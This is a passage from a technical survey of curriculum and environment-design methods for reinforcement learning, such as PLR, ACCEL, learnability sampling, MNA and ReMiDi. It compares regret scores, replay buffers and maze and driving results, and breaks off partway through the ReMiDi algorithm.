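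PLR and Robust PLR used the same scores, buffer size and replay probability within each environment, so the difference between them comes from whether the student learns from new random levels. Jiang and colleagues tuned most of these settings for PLR and reused them for Robust PLR, which if anything favours PLR.

In CarRacing, Robust PLR had a significantly higher average than every other method. It also clearly beat PLR on 19 of the 20 circuits and tied with it on the Dutch one. Its students did this with half as many policy updates.

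Robust PLR's lead over PLR in mazes is less certain. It did better on both versions of Labyrinth, but on one of the sixteen-room tests it scored 0.8 and PLR scored 1.0. The significant result came from comparing the methods after equal numbers of policy updates, which took Robust PLR 500 million steps instead of 250 million. Robust PLR averaged 0.7 in that comparison. Its students had learned something close to the right-hand rule, which is to follow the wall on the right until reaching the exit.

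Both forms of PLR also trained on increasingly complex mazes without a learned generator. The random mazes stayed the same on average throughout training, but the shortest paths in the replayed mazes kept getting longer. Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED and REPAIRED needed many times more policy updates to reach the same complexity.

Scoring levels takes time. In the mazes, each form of PLR took about 100 hours, two and a half times as long as domain randomization, and REPAIRED was as slow as PAIRED. Comparing the methods by steps therefore makes replay look somewhat better than comparing them by time would.

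REPAIRED did much better than PAIRED in both environments, which suggests that replay limits the damage a bad generator can do. But it only matched domain randomization in the mazes and did worse on the circuits. With replay, a learned generator did worse than a random one, even though both methods have the same guarantee at equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to train the PAIRED teacher.

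They also tested AttentionAgent, an existing driving system that had trained for 8.2 billion steps. It averaged 477 on the twenty Formula 1 circuits, compared with 534 for Robust PLR, but scored higher on ten of them. It did far better in Monaco, for example, but had a negative score on the American circuit. Only one trained copy of AttentionAgent was available, so this comparison is weak evidence of which method is better in general. Still, changing how levels were chosen was enough to make a standard student competitive with a specialized system.

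### ACCEL and edits to stored levels

A random generator starts from scratch each time, so it can't build on a useful maze that it made earlier. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, addressed this with ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. ACCEL follows Robust PLR but adds edited copies of replayed levels:

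1. The student trains on a level from the buffer.
2. The program makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal.
3. The student plays the edited level without learning from it, and the program calculates a score.
4. The edited level enters the buffer if its score is high enough.

In the mazes, ACCEL starts with empty rooms. Once the student can cross an empty room easily, versions with a few walls score higher and replace it in the buffer. ACCEL then edits those versions. The edits are random, but complexity builds up because the buffer keeps the levels that the student can still learn from.

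Parker-Holder and colleagues assume that similar levels have similar regret, and therefore that a small change to a useful level will often produce another useful one. This doesn't always hold in mazes, where one extra block can close the only gap in a wall and reduce the regret to 0. Such edits do little harm in ACCEL because it scores every new version before the student trains on it, although each failed edit uses up an episode.

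In the main maze experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained students for 20,000 policy updates, or about 350 million steps, with five runs per method. The random generator for domain randomization and Robust PLR placed 0 to 60 blocks in each maze. ACCEL's mazes soon had more blocks and longer solutions than the other methods' mazes. On the test mazes, ACCEL's students succeeded on nearly every attempt, compared with less than 80% for Robust PLR, the next best method. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a few bad runs or difficult mazes would barely affect them.

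This lead has not appeared in every later test. ACCEL did no better than Robust PLR in the five-run comparison with the repaired versions of PAIRED.

ACCEL resembles POET, but it trains one student on all its levels and uses estimated regret in place of POET's hand-chosen score limits. On the same two-legged walking task, Parker-Holder and colleagues reached terrain about as complex as POET's using a single graphics processor and less than 0.05% of POET's training steps. Because estimated regret doesn't depend on one task's reward scale, they could use the same method for mazes and walking.

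### Task–level pairs that are mostly unsolvable

Replay can only choose among the levels that its generator and edits produce. If one random level in 100,000 has the structure a student needs to practise on, PLR must generate and score 100,000 levels on average to find one, and each level takes an episode of play. Jiang and colleagues expected random search to become ineffective in larger, more complicated environments, and researchers have since tested how rare useful levels can be before replay fails.

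One such test comes from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, who used random pairs of grid levels and instructions. Each level had up to six rooms, and an instruction could have up to five steps, such as going to a ball and then opening a red door. The student received a reward of 1 for completing the whole instruction and nothing for partial progress. Only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable.

Robust PLR and ACCEL both trained capable students under these conditions, while domain randomization failed. The share of solvable pairs in their buffers rose steadily and approached 100%. No part of the system checked directly for solvability, but the regret estimate was enough to filter out unsolvable pairs because it stays low when no attempt earns a reward.

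Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then limited each instruction to objects present in the level. This raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%, and domain randomization caught up with Robust PLR and ACCEL at a success rate of about 92% on hand-designed tests. The replay methods improved by only 1 to 3 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence that replay protects students from unsolvable levels, because its advantage nearly disappeared once most of those levels were removed. A better generator can therefore sometimes replace an adaptive teacher.

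About 2.7% of random draws, or one in 37, are solvable, so even a short run of draws gives PLR something to replay. Some of the solvable pairs are easy enough for a beginner to start learning from. ACCEL's edits helped it learn faster than Robust PLR early in training and do better on the worst-case problems, but the two methods had similar average results at the end.

ACCEL's results also depended on how much each edit changed. Each edit in the main experiments made between 7 and 10 changes to the level, the instruction or both. Performance fell by about 40% with one change per edit and by about 15% with three, while increasing the number to 20 made almost no difference. Disabling changes to either levels or instructions also made the results significantly worse. A single change may often break the match between the level and the instruction, for example by adding an instruction to fetch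 a key that isn't there, so that a second change is needed to restore it.

### Rare levels and the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests replay on much rarer levels. In its main example, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training levels, the cheese is in the top left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does as well in those levels as one that learns to go to the cheese, but it will fail when the cheese is somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the student remains capable but pursues a goal its designer did not intend.

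Ordinary training gives the student little incentive to learn the right goal. If the cheese is in the corner in 999 levels out of 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 of the average return. The paper's first theorem generalizes this. If training stops once a policy is within ε of the best average return, and the levels that distinguish the two goals make up no more than ε of the training set, training can end with a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal.

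Minimax regret removes this loophole, because the mouse's regret is high when the cheese is away from the corner, and a teacher could choose only those levels. By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average return on any mix of levels. This holds when the student can see the whole level, as the mouse can. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker for a student with a partial view, who may be unable to avoid some regret.

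The experiments varied the share of separating levels from one in ten to one in 100,000. With domain randomization, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless separating levels made up about 10% of training. With robust PLR or ACCEL, it learned the right goal at 1%, and with some versions at lower shares too. Their buffers contained many more separating levels than the random generator produced, which confirms that replay can amplify a rare kind of level once it has found some.

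But each method failed when separating levels were too rare, at least when it had to estimate regret from the student's own results. ACCEL generally worked with rarer separating levels than Robust PLR did, because it could make many variations of one useful maze. In these experiments, the researchers restricted ACCEL to edits that never moved the cheese into or out of the corner, so it couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When they lifted this restriction, ACCEL learned the right goal even though the original generator never produced a separating level. Robust PLR can't do this because it only replays levels that the generator has made.

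Random edits are only a partial solution, because they must reach useful levels through intermediate versions that also score well. The problem also grows with level size. Mead and colleagues returned to a learned generator because replay methods failed in their larger key-and-door mazes.

Finding the rare levels doesn't help if the score ranks them too low. In another game, the mouse collects keys and earns reward by opening chests with them. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The separating levels have ten keys and only three chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys there wastes time. The program estimated the best possible return on a level from the highest return the student had achieved on it. With so few chests, the student rarely got a high return by chance, so the program underestimated the best return and therefore the regret.

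ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization, because the wrong levels scored highly and ACCEL filled the buffer with variations of them. When the researchers used a search algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three games they tested, even when the generator produced only one separating level in 100,000.

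## Substitute scores for regret and the levels they pick

In the keys-and-chests game, replay picked the wrong levels because the estimate of the best possible return was too low. Every replay method has some version of this problem, because nobody knows the best policy for each level in advance. One option is to train a separate policy on each level and see how well it does. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes too much computing for a teacher to assess more than a few levels. A policy trained only on a hard level may also fail to solve it, even if a student with practice on easier levels could. Most methods therefore estimate regret from the student's own attempts.

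### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues looked for alternatives to PLR's original score, the absolute gap between value estimates and returns, because it doesn't generally correspond to regret. A return below the estimate raises the score as much as a return equally far above it, which can steer training toward policies with erratic results. They used two other scores instead, and most later work adopted them.

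Positive value loss counts only the moments when the student did better than it predicted:

PVL = (1/T) × Σ_t max(A_t, 0)

A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

δ_t = r_{t+1} + γ·V(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t)

T is the number of steps in the episode, and V(o_t) is the value estimate after observation o_t. δ_t is the reward at step t plus the new value estimate, minus the old estimate. The advantage, A_t, adds up these differences from step t onward. The discount factor γ and a second factor λ, between 0 and 1, give later differences less weight. The "max" replaces a negative total with 0.

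If the student has just beaten its own prediction, it probably has something to learn from the level. But the score measures this improvement against what the current policy achieves, and Jiang and colleagues note that this policy may be far from the best one. Their other score, maximum Monte Carlo, uses the student's record on the level instead:

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t))

R_max is the highest return the student has ever achieved on this level, so one good attempt can affect the score long after the policy has changed. The formula suits tasks that give their reward at the end of the episode. If rewards arrive throughout the episode, R_max includes rewards the student has already collected, while a value estimate made halfway through covers only those still to come. In their driving experiments, Jiang and colleagues therefore compared R_max with only the first value estimate of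 the episode.

### One maze through both scores

We can compare the long solvable maze (c), where a strong agent earns 0.64, with the unsolvable maze (d). To keep the arithmetic short, we set γ and λ to 1 and use value estimates from only four moments in the episode. Each A_t is then the final return minus the value estimate at that moment.

| Attempt | Value estimates | Return | Best return so far | PVL | MaxMC |
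|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c), solved this time | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| (c), failed, but solved earlier | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.44 |
| (c), never solved | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| (d), unsolvable | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

When the student fails a maze it solved earlier, positive value loss drops to 0 because the student did worse than predicted at every step. But maximum Monte Carlo rises, because the earlier success showed that a return of 0.64 is possible.

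The last two rows are identical, so neither score distinguishes (c) from (d), even though a student that never solves (c) has a regret of 0.64 there and 0 on (d). With λ below 1, a failed attempt can get a small positive value loss if the value estimates rise for a while before they fall, but this can happen in an unsolvable maze too. The problem also affects mazes that the student rarely solves. A student that succeeds once in twenty attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing ten in a row.

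Trivial mazes should score close to 0, but only if the value estimates are accurate. The student sees only a small patch of the maze, so its first estimate is roughly an average over all the mazes that look the same from the start. If that average is 0.7 and a trivial maze always returns 0.964, the student beats its first prediction on every attempt. Both scores can then stay positive even after the student has mastered the maze.

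### Replay buffers full of solved levels

Rutherford and colleagues tested the two scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses laser distance readings to reach a goal without hitting walls. For a student trained with PLR, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over its range of success rates and compared each level's scores with the student's success rate on that level.

On solvable levels where every success is worth about the same, regret falls as the success rate rises, so a good estimate of regret should fall too. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly instead. It also didn't correlate with p(1 − p), which the researchers call learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that solved levels often scored as high as useful ones. The researchers conclude that these scores track success rather than regret. The correlations are weak,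 though, so the scores may contain little information about either. The researchers suspect the cause is poor value estimates, because the robot sees so little of each level.

That test used one student in one simulator. The contents of the replay buffers, averaged over training and three runs, are stronger evidence:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
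| Random | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Chosen by learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The replay methods removed many of the levels that the student always failed, so the student's mean success rate is higher on their levels than on random ones. But they mostly replaced those levels with ones the student could already solve. A buffer will always contain some levels that the student has mastered since it last played them, but learnability was also very low among the 50 highest-scoring levels.

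This fits the results from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, where replay helped mainly when most of the random pairs were unsolvable. Mead and colleagues explain that both scores tend to be low on unsolvable levels because they depend on good returns, and that the scores favour levels with a high success rate for the same reason.

In JaxNav, this removed most of replay's advantage over domain randomization. When four robots shared each level, neither PLR nor ACCEL did better than training on random levels. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates on random solvable levels.

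### Sampling for Learnability

The alternative that Rutherford and colleagues propose does not estimate regret at all. Sampling for Learnability (SFL) measures how often the student solves each level and calculates

learnability = p × (1 − p)

This is 0 × 1 = 0 for a level the student never solves, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 (the maximum) for one it solves half the time, and 1 × 0 = 0 for one it always solves. The method therefore gives no weight to either kind of degenerate level, and it doesn't use the value estimates.

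The factor p is the chance that an attempt gives the student a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much its success rate can still improve. Their product is a rough measure of expected improvement. Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier proved, for two simple learning problems, that choosing the level with the highest product gives the largest expected improvement at each step. The product is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it is highest on levels where the student's results are least consistent.

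In single-robot JaxNav, the procedure was as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and let the student play each one for 2,000 steps without learning.
2. Keep the 100 levels with the highest learnability.
3. Train on levels drawn from this set for 50 policy updates, then start again.

In the Minigrid mazes, only half of each training batch came from the selected levels, and the rest were random.

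To compare the resulting students' robustness without relying on a few hand-drawn mazes, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels, had each student play every level ten times, and picked out the levels where that student did worst. The student then played those levels again, so that bad luck would not count against it. In both single-robot JaxNav and Minigrid, SFL students did better on their worst levels than students trained by other methods did on theirs. On the usual hand-drawn Minigrid mazes, most methods scored about the same. SFL also beat domain randomization and the replay methods in JaxNav with four robots, and beat domain randomization and PLR in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals change from task to task.

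One other method matched standard SFL in single-robot JaxNav. It was a version of SFL that ranked levels by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, and generated only solvable levels, which makes the ranking close to true regret. This suggests that the regret objective works well in this task and that the problem lies in the usual estimates of regret. When unsolvable levels were allowed, the same ranking did badly because it became a minimax teacher, giving every unsolvable level the maximum score of 1.

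Rutherford and colleagues also tried giving the same score to every level that the student solved sometimes but not always. This did worse than p(1 − p) but beat the regret-based methods in single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the gain in those environments must therefore come from leaving out the levels that the student always or never solves.

### Objections to learnability

Measuring success rates takes many attempts. With the JaxNav settings, each search for new levels uses 10 million simulation steps, while the 50 policy updates that follow use about 6.6 million. Even so, a single-robot run took only about 46 minutes with SFL, compared with 42 for ordinary PLR and 84 for Robust PLR, because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel and the search involves no policy updates. The search is more of a burden on slower tasks. With four robots, SFL took 25 hours and ACCEL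 18 on the same kind of graphics card. Few simulators are as fast as these, so the search could add more time elsewhere.

The formula also assumes that every attempt either succeeds or fails. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the student's rewards over repeated attempts at the same level. That works only if the variation comes from the student. If a level's rewards depend heavily on luck, they will keep varying after the student has learned everything it can.

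*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) keeps p(1 − p) but changes the task. It adds a specific goal to each training level in Craftax, a survival game that rewards many small achievements. Reaching the goal ends the episode and earns a bonus of at least twice the student's usual return in the main game. Without the bonus, the student collected the easy rewards and ignored the goal, so its success rate did not reflect how hard the level was. This fix requires a person or program to define a sensible goal for each level.

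A third objection is that learnability has no minimax regret guarantee. A level that the student never solves scores 0, even though it may have the highest regret. In practice, the regret-based methods don't have the guarantee either, because the guarantee requires an equilibrium and exact regret. SFL also did best on the worst-case tests, which come closer to measuring what the guarantee covers. But Rutherford and colleagues drew those test levels at random, so their results are weak evidence about rare kinds of level.

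### Regret and success scores in driving

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (August 2026) gives a less one-sided comparison. It uses PLR to choose among real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. A single policy controls all the vehicles that the program steers, and the success rate is the share of those vehicles that reach their goals. The program can therefore calculate learnability from ordinary training episodes, without a separate search.

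With 1,000 training scenes, PLR students reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than students trained by domain randomization. Maximum Monte Carlo was the most reliable regret score, and with 10,000 scenes it cut the number of steps needed by more than 55%. With 80,000 scenes, learnability did best, cutting the steps by 72%. A simple rule that favoured crowded scenes did equally well there, but not with fewer scenes.

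Positive value loss and PLR's original score performed better with 10,000 scenes than with 1,000. The researchers attribute this to better value estimates from more varied experience, which supports Rutherford and colleagues' explanation for the failures in JaxNav. PLR's original score also rose with the number of collisions, because a large penalty raises a scene's score and makes the scene more likely to be replayed.

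The regret scores favoured scenes with heavy traffic, while learnability shifted the selection toward scenes with few vehicles. If one of two cars fails, p is 0.5 and learnability is 0.25, but if one of twenty fails, learnability is only 0.0475. Each kind of score can therefore miss scenes that the other picks. In a small test, ranking scenes by their average rank under maximum Monte Carlo and a stricter form of learnability did at least as well early in training as either score alone.

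No score in the study was best at every scale. The study also provides little evidence about unsolvable levels. People drove through these scenes, so most of the goals should be reachable, and a score mainly has to filter out scenes the student has already mastered.

### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead and colleagues returned to estimating regret. They argue that a hard level is likely to produce disappointing attempts, which positive value loss ignores, and unlikely to produce the one very good attempt that maximum Monte Carlo depends on. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), is based on moments when the student seemed to be doing well but then fell short.

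It begins with a simple argument. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the value estimates are exact. If the student reached a promising position at step t, another policy could repeat the same moves and then continue as the student normally would from there. The best possible return must therefore be at least

max over t of (discounted reward up to step t + γ^t × V(o_t))

Subtracting V(o_0), the student's expected return from the start, gives a lower bound on its regret. This bound can be positive even if the student doesn't solve the level.

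The full score makes the same comparison from every step of the episode. It subtracts the outcome that followed from the best outcome that seemed available along the way, and averages the results over different distances ahead. In the example table, with γ and λ again set to 1, the highest value estimates from each step to the end of the failed attempt are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The student earned 0, so the average gap is about 0.23. For the successful attempt, the gap is 0 because no value estimate was higher than the final return. Positive value loss ranks the two attempts in the opposite order.

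The argument fails when the value estimates are too high. In the unsolvable maze (d), the true value is 0 everywhere, but the student may estimate a return of 0.3 because a corridor looks like one that led to the goal in other mazes. Its failed attempt there also scores 0.23. A learned teacher trained on this score could do well by building mazes that look promising but can't be solved, which would bring back the minimax problem in a new form. Looking fewer steps ahead makes overestimates less likely to matter, but it also lowers the regret estimate.

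Mead and colleagues therefore add a rule that gives a level a score of 0 if the student has never solved it. This removes every unsolvable level, but also solvable levels that the student has yet to solve, including (c) in the third row of the table, where the true regret is 0.64.

A level gets its full score after a single success, so the method is quite different from learnability sampling on levels the student seldom solves. At a success rate of 5%, learnability is 0.0475, less than a fifth of its maximum, while MNA can be high because most attempts fail. The experiments tested the score with the rule included, so they don't show how many useful levels the rule excluded.

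### Dynamic generation and maze size

MNA also supplies the teacher's reward in Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), the method that builds a maze while the student explores it. The score is an average over the steps of an episode, so the program can split it up and pay the teacher as the student goes along. If G_t is the estimated regret at step t, the reward for a placement is

teacher's reward = (1/T) × Σ G_t, summed over the student's steps until the teacher's next placement

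Mead and colleagues tested students on eight hand-designed mazes. In the harder version, the student had to find a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. The table gives average success rates over eight training runs, and the sizes refer to the training mazes. A dash means the researchers did not report that combination.

| Method | 13 × 13, no key | 13 × 13, key | 17 × 17, key | 21 × 21, key |
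|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | – | – |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | – | – |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | – | – |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | – | – |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | – | – |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | – | – |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Whole maze built in advance, with MNA | 0.34 | 0.08 | – | – |
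| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Choosing levels by a bad score can work worse than choosing them at random. In the key mazes, agents trained with domain randomization solved about half the tests, while those trained with PLR using positive value loss solved 3%. Changing only the score to MNA raised PLR's success rate to 84%. SFL did better than domain randomization but much worse than MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that an episode's final outcome provides too little information when only a few levels require the key.

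The mazes built in advance gave very poor results even with the new score, so MNA alone doesn't explain DEGen's improvement. DEGen's advantage over replay is clearest at 21 × 21, where random generation and random edits rarely produce a maze that needs the key. At 17 × 17, it nearly tied with PLR. DEGen also took about 26 hours per run in the smaller mazes, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL, which is hard to justify where their results are so close.

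MNA did worse than maximum Monte Carlo when Mead and colleagues used ACCEL to train students on small levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto storage squares. The students solved 21% of the tests with MNA and 51% with maximum Monte Carlo. Students trained with DEGen solved 49%. A Sokoban level is impossible if even one box or storage square is out of reach, and most random levels are impossible. MNA and maximum Monte Carlo both exclude levels that no attempt has solved, but the researchers suspect that too many of the remaining levels are hard, so a score that favours hard levels picks ones the student isn't ready for.

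SFL solved 2% of the Sokoban tests, and domain randomization solved none. SFL remeasures every success rate in each search, so if an agent early in training solves a level once by luck and then fails it, the next search may not select that level. Maximum Monte Carlo keeps the return from the lucky success. This might explain part of the difference, although the researchers did not test it.

### A classifier for feasible levels

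So and colleagues treat solvability as something to learn during training. They study avoid problems, in which a controller has to keep a system out of dangerous states, such as keeping a car from crashing. Each level is a set of parameters for the starting state, the physics and the danger zones. In one example, a car starts at high speed in an extreme snowstorm and no controller can keep it on the road. They call parameters feasible if some policy can stay safe under them. They aim to find as many feasible parameters as possible and learn a policy that is safe on all of them.

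Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), keeps a permanent list of parameters on which a policy has ever been safe, because one safe run in a deterministic environment proves that the parameters are feasible. An unsafe run doesn't prove that they are infeasible, since the policy may just be bad. FGE trains a classifier on a mixture of examples from this list, all labeled feasible, and recent attempts, labeled by their outcome.

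Suppose a share s of the training examples for some parameters comes from the permanent list, and the current policy is safe there with probability p. The ideal classifier's output is

estimated feasibility = s + (1 − s) × p

For infeasible parameters, s and p are both 0, so the output is 0. If the policy was once safe on some parameters but now always fails on them, and s is 0.5, the output is 0.5, so those parameters can still count as feasible. In theory, the classifier never marks infeasible parameters as feasible. A real neural network only approximates this classifier and can mislabel infeasible parameters that resemble feasible ones.

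If the parameters are feasible but no policy has yet been safe there, s and p are again 0, and the classifier can't distinguish them from infeasible ones. FGE differs from the other methods in what it does next. It draws its training levels from three sources:

- the designer's original distribution
- parameters that the classifier considers infeasible, for exploration
- parameters known to be feasible on which the current policy does badly, for rehearsal

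The rehearsal levels are the worst cases among levels that some policy has already solved, so the teacher can choose them by minimax without picking impossible ones. The best possible result on these levels is known to be a safe run, so regret can be calculated without a substitute score.

In one experiment, a simulated one-legged robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. The policy quickly learned to stay safe on flat ground, and the classifier marked those starting positions as feasible. Exploration then shifted to the gap until about a third of all samples came from there, and the robot eventually learned to recover there. PAIRED, ACCEL and SFL did not concentrate training on the gap in this way.

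So and colleagues also measured coverage of hard parameters, which at least one method could make safe but domain randomization never did. FGE covered over 50% more of these than the best existing method. Coverage fell sharply when they removed exploration, and training became unstable without rehearsal. The measure excludes feasible parameters that every method failed, so the total FGE missed is unknown. FGE also depends on deterministic physics, because a single safe run in a random environment could be luck.

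### Levels that nobody has solved

All these methods have to decide what to do with a level on which every attempt has failed:

| Method | Treatment of a level nobody has solved | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by 1 − p, without a solvability check | highest possible score | training fills with unsolvable levels |
| PVL | usually close to 0 | rarely replayed |
| MaxMC | 0 or below | rarely replayed |
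| SFL | exactly 0 | never selected, though it may appear among random training levels |
| MNA | 0 by rule | rarely replayed until the first success |
| FGE | marked as infeasible | chosen on purpose for exploration |

All of these methods except FGE and ranking by 1 − p avoid impossible levels by temporarily setting aside solvable levels that are still too hard for the student as well. They depend on practice on easier levels eventually leading to a first success on the harder ones. This often happens in mazes, because a student that gets better at following corridors starts to solve longer mazes. It is less likely when the hard levels require a skill that the easier ones never teach, such as using a key or recovering over a gap.

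FGE avoids that assumption but carries a different risk. Its exploration helps if a fair share of the unsolved levels are feasible, as they were around the robot's gap. If it drew from random pairs like those of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, where only 2.7% were solvable, nearly all of its exploration would go to unsolvable levels.

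## T-mazes and regret that cannot be reduced

Even with exact estimates of regret, a teacher can choose bad levels. If two levels look the same to the student but require opposite actions, the student's regret on them stays high however long it trains. The teacher will then keep choosing those levels after the student has learned all it can from them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this problem regret stagnation and proposes a way to avoid it.

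### Two mazes that look the same

That paper's example is a pair of T-mazes, where the student stands at a junction and goes left or right. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, but the student can't see the goal. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one, and either turn ends the episode.

Suppose the student goes left with probability q. The best policy for either maze earns 1, so the student's regret is

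goal on the left: 1 − (2q − 1) = 2(1 − q)

goal on the right: 1 − (1 − 2q) = 2q

A student that always goes left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other. The student's worst-case regret is lowest at q = 1/2, when it goes left or right with equal probability. Its expected return is then 0 and its regret is 1 in both mazes.

Ordinary mazes in this example give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so regret on them never exceeds 0.9. A regret-maximising teacher therefore chooses the T-mazes even over an ordinary maze that the student always fails. At equilibrium it picks each T-maze half the time. If it picked one T-maze more often than the other, the student could lower its regret by turning towards that maze's goal more often.

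The T-mazes are solvable, since one of the two turns reaches the goal, but not trivial, since the student fails half the time. The student learns nothing from them because it already plays as well as its information allows. PAIRED's guarantee that a minimax regret policy solves every solvable level doesn't apply here, because it requires that a single policy can solve them all.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* splits the regret on a mix of levels into two parts:

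average regret = (best average return − student's average return) + irreducible regret

The best average return is what the best single policy earns on the whole mix of levels, and the irreducible regret is the regret that even this policy has. On an equal mix of T-mazes, a student that guesses has a regret of 1, all of it irreducible. On an ordinary maze that the student always fails, the regret is 0.9, and training can remove all of it. The teacher is rewarded for the total regret, including the part that training cannot reduce.

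### Why learning stops

Regret stagnation has two parts. First, the minimax regret criterion does not rank the policies that satisfy it. Any policy that guesses evenly in the T-mazes has a maximum regret of 1, whether it solves every ordinary maze or turns in circles in all of them. Second, once training reaches equilibrium, the student stops improving on levels the teacher does not select, so which of these policies it ends up with depends on chance and on what it learned earlier.

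This weakens the guarantee against learning the wrong goal. When the student has only a partial view, the guarantee allows it to fall further short of the best average return, by an extra amount that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls the irreducible regret gap. The gap is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the irreducible regret of the levels the student will face after training. If one policy can solve all the ordinary mazes and the student will face only those, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. The return in these mazes is at most 0.9, so a student that solves none of them can still satisfy the guarantee.

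Forcing the teacher to vary its choices helps only for a while. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, add an entropy bonus with weight α to the teacher's objective. They prove that, with regret as the score, training converges to a point where neither the teacher nor the student can gain by small changes. Convergence does not prevent stagnation, which happens at equilibrium. The bonus does spread the teacher's choices across levels, because the teacher's best response gives a level with regret G a weight proportional to e^(G/α).

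If α is 0.1, an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9 gets about 37% of the weight of a T-maze. Once the student has cut that regret to 0.5, the maze gets less than 1%. The student would start learning ordinary mazes and then see fewer and fewer of them. Beukman and colleagues also expect stronger entropy bonuses or slower teachers to help somewhat without removing the cause.

### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

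Their solution, called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, keeps the minimax regret policy wherever training has already settled it and changes it only elsewhere. It relies on the trajectory, which is the record of what the student has seen and done so far in an episode.

1. Solve the usual minimax regret game, which gives a policy and the set of levels that the teacher uses.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour on every trajectory that can occur when it plays those levels.
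3. Remove those levels from the teacher's options.
4. Solve the game again, letting the student change its behaviour only on other trajectories.
5. Repeat until the teacher has used every level.

In the example, the first round fixes the student's behavior in the T-mazes, where it guesses from then on. In the next round the teacher can choose only ordinary mazes, so the mazes with the highest regret are now ones the student can learn to solve.

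The paper's refinement theorem guarantees that, after each round, the new policy still has the smallest possible worst-case regret over all levels. On levels that no earlier round used, its worst-case regret is no higher than the previous policy's. On levels from earlier rounds, its regret doesn't change. The student could always keep its previous policy, so solving the new game can't increase its worst-case regret on the unused levels. Its behaviour on the earlier levels is fixed, so its regret there stays the same.

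However, "no higher" does not necessarily mean lower. For example, some ordinary mazes might begin with a view identical to a T-maze's junction and all have the goal on the left. The student still has to guess at that view, because an earlier round fixed its behaviour there.

"Bayesian" refers to a further theorem. On every trajectory the student can encounter, its policy is the best response to some belief about which level it is in, and the student updates that belief by Bayes' rule.

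Beukman and colleagues use a betting game to show the flaw in a simpler-looking fix, which is to recalculate regret after each observation and minimize the worst case from there. The student is in level A or level B, sees a signal that is right 99% of the time, and then bets $100 on which level it is in. If it trusts the signal, it averages 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = $98 in either level, for a regret of $2. But both levels are still possible after the signal, so a student that minimizes its worst-case regret from that point ignores how likely each one is and bets at random. It averages $0, for a regret of $100 over the whole game. The round-by-round method avoids this problem because it doesn't change the student's behavior on trajectories that earlier rounds have settled.

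### The ReMiDi algorithm

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, turns this definition into a training method. The exact version trains a new teacher and a new policy to equilibrium in every round. During play, it uses the policy from the earliest round in which the current trajectory could have occurred. The version in the experiments is a simpler one built on Robust PLR:

1. Run Robust PLR with one replay buffer for a fixed number of iterations, 1,000 in the mazes.
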